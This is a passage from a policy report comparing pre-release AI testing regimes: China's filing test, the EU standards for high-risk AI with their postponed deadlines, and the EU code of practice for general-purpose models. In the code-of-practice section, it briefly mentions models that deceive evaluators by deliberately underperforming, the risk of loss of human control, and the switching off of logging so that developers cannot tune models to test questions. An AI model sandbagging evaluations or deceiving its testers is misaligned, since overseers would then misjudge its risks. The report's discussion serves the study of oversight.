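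The choice of questions can matter more than any of this. The company writes the question bank itself, and easier questions could raise a service's score from 88% to 93% without any change to the model. The 90% pass mark also applies to all 31 risks combined. The standard calls for at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14, so the company can distribute the remaining 870 of the 2,000 questions as it likes. If it writes only 50 questions about terrorism, around 25 will be in a sample of 1,000, and the service could fail them all and still score about 97.5%. An overall pass mark is therefore poorly suited to rare but severe harms, where a few bad answers may be too many.

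### Who tests, and how many services have filed

TC260-003 lets the provider run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If the provider runs it, the people responsible for the company, the safety assessment and the legal part of the assessment all have to sign the report. Officials then do their own testing through accounts the company set up. Some of the lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced this testing to other organisations, but couldn't say which. The CAC had not published what it tests, so it is unclear whether officials apply the 90% limit to their own questions.

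Officials may expect companies to prepare far more test questions than the published minimum. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article in which people familiar with the matter said the regulator required between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test for safe answers, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. These figures are at least ten times those in the published documents.

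By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed a filing, including 133 in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's regular notice on filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had registered with local offices because they call a model someone else has already filed. Applications must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

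By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had been filed with the Cyberspace Administration of China, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot (Xinhua, *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China*, 2025). By the end of that year, the total had reached 748 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). The Chinese test is therefore one of the clearest examples of a testing standard widely used before release.

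The test's strictness is harder to judge because the government publishes successful filings but not failed ones. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. Some companies may keep retrying for a long time. Users also can't tell from a filing number how well the service scored, or on which questions.

A low score does not automatically end the process under TC260-003. A company that misses a requirement can report what it has done so far and how it plans to meet the requirement later. Its overall result is then that it "partially" meets the requirements, and the regulator decides what happens next.

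Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) write in *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) that it is unclear how far companies will follow the standards while rushing to develop new models. They also criticise the standards body for often withholding the full text of new standards for months. The authorities do act against AI products after launch. In its monthly digest *人工智能月刊* (2026), the law firm Merits & Tree reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, though it isn't clear how many had skipped filing.

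### How much of the test is political

Critics object that the tests chiefly check whether a chatbot is politically acceptable. CSET concludes that the standards reflect the leadership's concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed all expected content security to be "front and center" when officials test a model. Euronews (2024), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that CAC officials were testing models with questions about political topics and President Xi Jinping, and that popular chatbots declined to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. A later *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Magzter described an "ideological test" that chatbots must pass before going public.

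The text of the standard is broader than this. A company that wrote only the compulsory questions would have 450 on discrimination and 400 on socialist values, and some of those 400 would be about terrorism or pornography, which many other countries also restrict. The standard also lists privacy, defamation and trade secrets.

Actual testing seems more political than the list. The *Wall Street Journal* reports that roughly half of the questions a model had to decline related to political ideology and criticism. Officials can keep a service offline over a handful of political answers even if its average is well above 90%. The Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* argues that the government's top priority is controlling information, and that providers have lighter duties before release for other risks.

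### Severe risks

TC260-003 mentioned some of the dangers that Western developers cover in their safety frameworks. It told providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the risk that people could use generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But it set no questions, sample or limit for any of these dangers, so a company could not pass or fail on them.

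The 2025 standard omits the passage. Some questions about weapons could still come under terrorism or danger to people's health, but graders would check whether an answer contained prohibited content, which is different from measuring uplift. The standard doesn't test for deception or self-replication, and no published result on these risks would stop a filing.

Bit Wise points out that a system that lets the government decide which models go online might become a strong tool for governing the risks of frontier models. Officials already get access before launch and can hold a service back, so they would mainly need suitable tests and people able to run them, along with rules that also cover internal deployment.

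## The European standards for high-risk AI and the postponed deadlines

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires testing before release for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It leaves the details to harmonised standards, most of which are unfinished. By October 2026 only one had legal effect, and it covers how a company organises its work rather than how well its system performs. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for AI with certain sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

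A system is high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as in hiring, critical infrastructure or law enforcement. AI is also high-risk if it performs a safety function in a product, such as a lift or medical device, that already needs an outside safety check under the laws listed in Annex I. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, for which the Commission had not requested any standards by October 2026.

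The high-risk rules apply to the provider, usually the company that developed the system, when it first sells the system or puts it to use, including for its own purposes. An employer that builds a tool to rank its own job applicants therefore has the same duties as a company that sells one. The Chinese filing requirement, by contrast, does not cover internal deployment.

### From a general requirement to a presumption of conformity

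Since 1985, EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For high-risk AI, the method has five steps:

1. The law states a general requirement. Article 15 of the AI Act calls for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release, against metrics and thresholds that it defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose.
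2. The Commission sends the European standards organisations a request that lists the requirements it wants standards for.
3. A committee called JTC 21 writes the standards. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, set it up in June 2021.
4. The Commission checks each finished standard against the Act and the request.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and systems that follow the standard gain a presumption of conformity.

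Article 9 obliges a company whose software ranks job applicants to set a threshold, which the ISO and NIST documents do not, but the company decides what to measure and how many mistakes to accept. A cited standard on accuracy could set out how to choose a measure, run the test and record the results. If the company followed that standard and an authority later doubted the software, the authority would have to show that the software broke the law. The European Commission describes this in its guide to AI standards as a shift in the burden of proof.

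The presumption applies only to the requirements that a standard covers, which are shown in an annex matching its clauses to the articles of the Act. A company that follows a cybersecurity standard still has to show in some other way that it meets the accuracy requirements. Authorities can also rebut the presumption. The European Parliament or a member state can object that a cited standard falls short, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

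The Commission's review is meant to assess the substance of each standard, using a checklist that includes whether the standard leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce the tests. In February 2025, about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all existing drafts. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

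A standard could pass this review and still let the provider set the threshold. JTC 21's work on accuracy has to cover both software that marks exams and software that helps border guards, so a single minimum figure seems unlikely.

### What a provider does without a standard

The duties in the Act apply whether or not a standard exists. A provider that has no standard to follow, or chooses not to follow one, must describe in its technical documentation how it met each requirement. The recruitment company would choose its own measure of accuracy, perhaps how often the software ranks a qualified applicant below an unqualified one. It would then set a limit, test against it and explain why the limit is suitable. It would not know whether the explanation was good enough until an authority looked at the file.

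For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider carries out this assessment itself, with or without a standard. It then signs a declaration of conformity and can release the system. In these cases, the Act binds the provider but doesn't require an outsider to confirm the test results.

However, providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved. Missing standards can therefore change who runs the assessment and how much it costs. The newsletter adamleonsmith, by the standards expert Adam Leon Smith, gives an example from the EU's rules on radio equipment. Nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body until the Commission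 accepted a standard on certain cybersecurity duties in 2025.

Under Article 41, the Commission can substitute common specifications for standards. It writes these technical requirements itself and adopts them as a legal act, and systems that follow them gain the same presumption of conformity. It may do so only if it has requested a standard and the standards organisations have refused, missed the deadline, or produced something that departs from the request or does not sufficiently address fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard on the subject and none expected within a reasonable period. A provider that departs from common specifications must justify that its own solution is at least as good.

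The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications at that stage. It said it valued the consensus that goes into standards and might issue guidance to fill the gaps instead, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. Guidance is quicker to produce but gives no presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadline again since then, so the deadline condition in Article 41 would probably no longer prevent the Commission from using it. The Commission could still say that it expects the standards soon.

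### The missed deadlines and the October 2025 decision

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final. The deadline was April 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by JTC 21's secretariat to national officials. The committee missed it. In June 2025 the Commission issued a new request and moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the Annex III duties were due to begin. Even if the committee had met the new deadline, the affected providers would have had almost no time to apply the standards.

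*AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, gives the second deadline as August 2025. That would have given the committee about two months, so the date in the presentation is more plausible. The committee missed the deadline whichever date is correct.

JTC 21's secretariat said progress was slow because the standards are technically complex and the first of their kind, agreement takes time, and many of the experts who joined had never written a standard. Smith's newsletter adds that the regulator was asking for standards in areas with no established state of the art. A committee can usually write down what good engineers already do, but for some of the AI Act's requirements, JTC 21 has to decide what good practice is. The companies that will have to follow the standards take part in that discussion.

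Late standards are also common in EU law. Smith mentions medical devices, machinery, and a revision of the cement standard that has been under way for more than a decade.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on the standards, aiming to have them available by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments, rather than writing them line by line.

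The boards also shortened the approval process. A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body, and then a formal vote by CEN's and CENELEC's members. The boards' decision lets a standard skip the vote if it gets a positive result in the enquiry. JTC 21 will address the comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it will start preparing as soon as the first is published.

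Suppose a consumer group points out during the enquiry that a test in the draft would miss a common kind of error, and the committee agrees. In the normal procedure, the committee could correct the test before the members voted. In the faster one, the test could be published uncorrected, and if the Commission cited it, companies that used it would be presumed to comply with the law. The Commission's review would then be the main remaining chance to catch the mistake.

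These changes were controversial inside the committee. Adam Leon Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, reports "heated debates" among the hundreds of experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. He sees a conflict between finishing in time for the law and producing technically sound standards with broad support. CEN and CENELEC defended the package as exceptional and temporary. They said they had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups, and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone.

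Their defence is reasonable for the enquiry but weaker for the drafting group, because people who comment on a nearly finished text usually have less influence than those who wrote it. The boards also did not get the standards by the date when the first duties were originally due to start.

### EN 18286 and the drafts behind it

CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of the requested standards, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system and supports Article 17 of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle.

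As under ISO/IEC 42001, the company is responsible for organising the testing. Article 17 requires the provider to have procedures for examining, testing and validating its system before, during and after development, and to state how often it will carry them out. It sets no limit on how many qualified applicants the recruitment software may miss.

The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 itself would satisfy Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable because of basic differences in what the two texts mean by "risk" and in the purpose of the management system. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act concerns harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably reuse some of its procedures, but the certificate does not give it a presumption of conformity.

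EN 18286 gained presumption of conformity only when the Commission cited it on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), an announcement by the British standards body BSI, had said on 23 July that the standard provided this presumption. The early claim did little practical harm because the duties had not started, but a company that relied on a similar claim about a later standard could be wrong about its legal position.

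The European Parliament's timeline, updated on 21 October 2026, lists EN 18286 as the only standard that had reached this stage. The others were still in development.

| Subject of the standard | What it supports in the AI Act | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Article 17 | Published in July, cited on 14 October |
| Risk management | Article 9 | In development |
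| Accuracy and robustness, within a wider "trustworthiness framework" | Article 15 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | Article 15 | In development |
| Datasets and bias | Article 10 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | Article 43 | In development |

The standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity come closest to a release test, but none of them can yet give a company a presumption of conformity. The risk management standard also matters, because Article 9 requires testing against thresholds.

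JTC 21 is also preparing an overview of how all these standards fit together, which may help companies find the right one. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* says the overview will contain no requirements or guidance and will not lead to presumption of conformity.

More standards will follow for companies covered by both the AI Act and an older product law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment, says the Commission should request these standards without undue delay. They are to build on the standards already cited for each law, so work on a medical-device version, for example, can't get very far until the general AI standards exist.

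There is little to report yet about who follows EN 18286, because it has had legal effect for less than two months and the duty it supports doesn't apply until December 2027.

### Two ways to postpone the duties

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to change the start of the high-risk duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Its proposal tied the start to the availability of help with compliance. The Commission would first decide that adequate support existed, which could include harmonised standards, common specifications or its own guidelines. The duties would begin six months after that decision for the uses in Annex III and twelve months after it for the products in Annex I. If the decision came late or never came, they would begin on a final date anyway. For Annex III, the rule was:

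start of duties = the earlier of (Commission decision + 6 months) and 2 December 2027

If the Commission had made its decision on 1 March 2027, the recruitment company's duties would have started on 1 September. A decision in August 2027 would have made no difference, because the six-month period would have ended after the final date.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the link to a Commission decision and kept the final dates. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties were due to begin.

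| | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Amendment in force since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the duties | A Commission decision that support is adequate, or a final date | A fixed date |
| Uses in Annex III | 6 months after the decision, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Annex I | 12 months after the decision, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
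| If standards are still missing on the last date | Duties start anyway | Duties start anyway |

The proposal would have allowed the duties to start earlier than the dates now in the law, but not later. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, which rule out an earlier start but let companies know when they have to be ready. Under the proposal, a small firm would have had to follow a standards committee's progress and then perhaps reorganise its work within six months.

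The proposal also gave the Commission and the committee considerable influence over the date. The Commission would have decided what counted as adequate, and might have accepted guidelines where companies wanted standards. Experts from companies that preferred later regulation would have had a reason to draft slowly, at least until the final date. A fixed date removes that incentive, because late standards would leave companies without the presumption of conformity and give them no more time.

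Neither design guarantees that a standard will exist when the duties begin. EN 18286 took about a year to go from public enquiry to citation. At the same pace, a draft that entered its enquiry in December 2026 would be cited around when the Annex III duties start, so providers would have to build and test their systems without it. The faster procedure may shorten that time, but the Commission has to review several standards in the same period, and most of them are more technical than EN 18286.

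The amendment says the Commission should ensure that support measures are ready in time, to avoid further delays. It doesn't say what happens if they are not. If the standards are late again, the EU can let the duties start without them, adopt common specifications, or amend the law a second time.

### Whether the delay was justified

The amendment gives two main reasons for the delay: standards and other guidance were late, and the national authorities and arrangements for assessing conformity were not set up on time. According to the amendment, keeping the August 2026 date would have risked significantly higher costs.

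The delay is easiest to defend for biometric systems, because their providers might have been unable to take a step the law required. Without standards, they would have needed a notified body to assess their systems. If the member states had not yet approved enough of those bodies, a company with a sound product might have found nobody who could legally assess it.

For other systems the problem is mainly cost. The recruitment company could have tested its software and documented its reasons in August 2026, since it assesses itself. But it might have had to pay for new tests when the standard came out. National authorities might also have interpreted "appropriate" accuracy differently, so that the same software was acceptable in Spain but not in Poland. Large companies can usually cope with this uncertainty better than small ones.

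The argument against the delay is that standards are voluntary, so the Act's duties apply without them, and providers had known those duties for two years. Legislators could have postponed only the rules for biometric systems, or started with the duties that need no technical standard, such as keeping documents. Instead, people whom an AI system turns down for a job or a loan will wait another 16 months for the Act's protections. Data protection and discrimination laws still apply in the meantime, but they do not require providers to test their systems against a threshold before release.

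The delay also lets more systems qualify for the Act's grace period. A high-risk system that is already lawfully on the market when the duties begin can stay there, and the amendment clarifies that the provider can keep selling further units of it. The provider has to comply only once it significantly changes the design. A recruitment company that releases its software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling that version in 2028 without meeting the new requirements. Under the original date, the company would have had to release the software before August 2026 to do this.

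The effect of the grace period depends on how often systems change. Software companies update their products frequently, and a new underlying model may well count as a significant change. A system that a customer installs and leaves unchanged for years could stay outside the rules for much longer. Systems intended for public authorities cannot rely on the grace period indefinitely, because the 2024 Act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for them.

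By July 2026, the first duties were days away and no standard had been cited, so a delay was probably unavoidable for some providers. Delaying the deadlines for every provider is harder to justify, because the Commission had known since April 2025 that the standards were late and could have prepared common specifications or guidance for the requirements that most needed them.

### Who sits on JTC 21 and what outsiders can see

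Once the Commission cites a standard, the EU's Court of Justice treats it as part of EU law. Most of the people who write these standards are not officials, and the public doesn't know who many of them are. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was not doing enough about this.

The group argued that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and JTC 21's minutes and working documents, make consultants declare their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. It suggested rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission.

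The Commission replied that it does not have the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. Under the standards organisations' code of conduct, participants who use information from the meetings outside the official minutes are also not to reveal other participants' identities or employers without consent.

On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts. This doesn't settle whether interests are balanced, because outsiders can't open the platform that holds the results, and "independents" is a loose category when part of the complaint is that nobody knows whom the consultants represent. A head count is also a poor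 measure of influence, since an expert whose employer pays for full-time work on a draft can do more than a volunteer who joins one meeting a month.

Civil society has some influence on the committee. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU funds these organisations' work on standards of all kinds, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000. The Commission acknowledges that the length of the process and the cost of taking part remain obstacles for them.

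The Commission also defends a large role for industry because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. Expert-group rules would require members to have no conflict of interest, which in the Commission's view would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a fair objection to copying those rules in full, but it doesn't explain why a company's engineer could not take part under the company's name.

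Seven Commission officials are registered as observers on JTC 21. They attend meetings and explain the law but can't vote and don't write the standards.

In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose these standards, which should now include EN 18286. But it argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which own the copyright and sell their standards through their members. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not convinced that the ruling settled this. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists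 of participants.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that her inquiry, which ended on 25 November 2026, found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

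The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and the Commission regards the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC as a matter for those bodies. However, the Commission writes the terms of each standardisation request. The current request already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have included small firms and civil society, so the Commission could ask for published minutes or affiliations in the next request.

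## The European code of practice for general-purpose models

Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU have had a legal duty to test them since 2 August 2025. Article 55 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires them to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. The duty applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations.

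No European standard contained such protocols when the duty began, because JTC 21 was working only on high-risk systems. ISO's overview of AI testing and NIST's draft on benchmark tests came out later.

The European Commission published the code of practice 23 days before the duty started. Nearly 1,000 participants helped to develop it, according to Hill (2025) in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under Article 55, developers can rely on the code to show that they comply until a harmonised standard comes out.

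That could take years, because the Commission had not requested a standard for these models by October 2026. The first standard for high-risk systems took almost three and a half years from request to legal effect. At that pace, a standard requested in December 2026 would take effect in about May 2030.

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and it doesn't give developers a presumption of conformity, which the Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all developers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is only for those whose models have systemic risk.

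### The framework and the list of risks

Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a developer's first task is to write a safety framework. The framework has to describe and justify the developer's "risk tiers" (levels of danger that a model might reach) and outline the safeguards for each. It also has to include an estimate of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities.

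The company frameworks that Marta Ziosi and colleagues compared often lacked such a justification. Ziosi was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the chapter.

The developer has to confirm its framework by whichever of these dates comes first:

deadline = the earlier of (notification to the Commission + 4 weeks) and (release − 2 weeks)

If a company notified the Commission of a new model on 1 September and planned to release it on 1 December, the deadline would be 29 September. If it instead planned to release on 5 October, the deadline would be 21 September. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation.

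The developer can change its framework, for example by raising a tier that one of its models is about to reach. But it must record how and why it made the change and send the AI Office the new version. It must also review the framework at least every 12 months after release, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests the framework is inadequate.

Next, the developer identifies the risks. Every signatory has to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer then looks for others, using sources such as incident reports and information about similar models. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, but the chapter doesn't specify how many or how detailed they must be.

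### Model evaluations and outside evaluators

The developer gathers background information on each risk, for instance from research papers, incident databases and a review of the training data, and then evaluates the model. The chapter suggests question sets, benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies, among other methods, but it doesn't name a particular test. Evaluations must be at least state of the art and include some open-ended testing, because a fixed set of questions can miss unexpected behaviour.

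The "state of the art" requirement changes over time. A test that was good enough in 2025 may be too easy for a model released in 2027, and the developer would then need a better one even if the code hadn't been amended. The disadvantage is that a company can't be certain in advance that its tests will satisfy the AI Office. The chapter does allow a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

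Testers also have to bring out the model's full ability. This is the capability elicitation that NAAIMES recommends, but the chapter ties it to the resources of the people who might misuse the model. If the scenario involves a well-funded criminal group, testers should give the model roughly the tools, prompts and computing power that such a group could get. Testers must also reduce the risk that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test.

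The chapter covers models rather than finished products, but developers must still consider the software a model is likely to run with, because tools can extend what the model can do.

A developer's own staff can do much of this testing, but qualified independent evaluators must also assess the model, and they need enough access to do so properly. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, lists some of the chapter's examples of such access, including access to the model's written reasoning, its internal activity, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators who could only use the public version might conclude that a model lacked a dangerous ability when a filter was hiding it.

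There are two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that has already been through the process or otherwise qualifies as a safe reference.
- The developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough and couldn't find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception saves developers from paying for the same tests on every minor update. But the comparison relies partly on benchmark scores, and if both models score near the top, the scores may not show that the new one is more capable. The second exception could become common if there are too few qualified evaluators, and a developer might not mind failing to find one. The chapter gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a reasonable search.

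The chapter requires signatories to carry out a full assessment before release and in other situations it specifies. During development, they run lighter tests, often automated, at points they choose themselves, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power. The results may lead them to start a full assessment early.

### Risk tiers and the decision to release

The developer compares the results with its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the developer always has a higher tier to compare the model against.

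Suppose the chatbot company that uses the imaginary Method C has trained a model of this class. For chemical weapons, it sets its first tier at an average score of 0.5 and its second at 1.5, and it requires extra filters for any model that reaches the first tier. Its model scores 0.9, so it adds the filters and tests again. A rival sets its first tier at 1.0 and releases a model with the same score without adding filters.

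Both companies can be following the code. The rival would have to justify choosing 1.0 and show that it had left an adequate safety margin, which would be difficult if the score had a margin of error of 0.1. The AI Office could reject that reasoning, but the rival would not have exceeded any numerical limit in the code.

If the developer decides a risk is unacceptable, it must not go ahead with the release. It can add safeguards and repeat the assessment, restrict who may use the model, or withhold it. This is a firmer consequence than any in the ISO and NIST documents, although it depends on the developer's own judgement.

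| Element of a release test | What the chapter fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model, considering the software and computing power it is likely to have in use | Which versions and settings to test |
| Method | State-of-the-art evaluations with strong elicitation | The actual tests and scenarios |
| Threshold | Measurable tiers, with reasons | The level of each tier |
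| Tester | The developer's team and independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Which evaluators to use |
| Consequence | No release while the risk is unacceptable | Whether it is acceptable, and which safeguards to add |

The developer explains its reasoning in a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the report covers the risks, safeguards and external evaluations, and is due before release. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim report instead and supply the full one up to 15 business days later.

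The developer doesn't have to wait for a reply before release, so by the time a European official finds a serious weakness in a Model Report, millions of people may already be using the model. In China, by contrast, a company can't launch a chatbot until the regulator accepts its filing.

Leaving numbers out of the code is reasonable because benchmarks soon become outdated, but the developer chooses both the test and the limit, and it has a commercial interest in finding the risk acceptable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports a similar criticism in an open letter to EU leaders. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about evaluation results and computing power for itself.

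Some of the chapter's requirements also remain open to interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the code, analyses only the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It recommends priorities and a detailed checklist. Developers would probably find a similar document on risk tiers even more useful.

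### Signatories and the companies that stayed out

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are much smaller developers. The safety chapter is relevant only to signatories that have a model with systemic risk.

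Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

Meta has not signed the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. This objection has some basis. For example, Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators, while the code makes them a normal part of testing. "State of the art" is also hard to define. But Meta must still comply with Article 55, and it may face more uncertainty without the code than with it.

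A developer that doesn't sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. Meta, for example, could design its own evaluation procedure and explain why that procedure identifies and reduces systemic risks well enough. The Commission says that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that take this route.

The code may also influence how officials judge companies that haven't signed. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters another way. If that is right, non-signatories can choose different methods but will still have to address much the same issues.

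The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list either. Article 55 applies to them only if they offer a systemic-risk model in the EU.

It is harder to find out how well the signatories follow the code. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out in July 2026 how its safety work aligns with the code, but this is the company's description of its own practice. Signatories send their full Model Reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

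The Future of Life Institute compared the code's requirement for external evaluators with the pre-release testing of one model from each of eight developers. Signatures to the safety chapter cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but not Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The comparison dates from November 2025 and includes models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't show what developers do now. It also leaves out most of the chapter, including the risk tiers.

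### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission couldn't enforce the duty during the duty's first year. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Hill.

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to take corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

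The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets the rules for the Commission's own tests. Officials can ask for a model's source code and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). They can demand at least as much access as the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing. Otherwise, the developer could learn the test questions and prepare the model for them.

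The Commission can appoint independent experts to run these tests. It has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer or another provider in at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence but may exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, since many of them work for developers.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so if there is a risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it has made a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act. This power is the closest the European rules come to making release depend on an official's decision, although developers don't need permission in advance.

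The AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 staff. Earlier in the year, about 40 of the office's 140 staff were working on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe. These staff have to read the Model Reports, follow up incidents and possibly run their own tests, so they will probably have to rely on developers' evidence for most models.

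The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give to external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. She told Euractiv that not every developer had received a request, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

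### Incidents during testing and the research exemption

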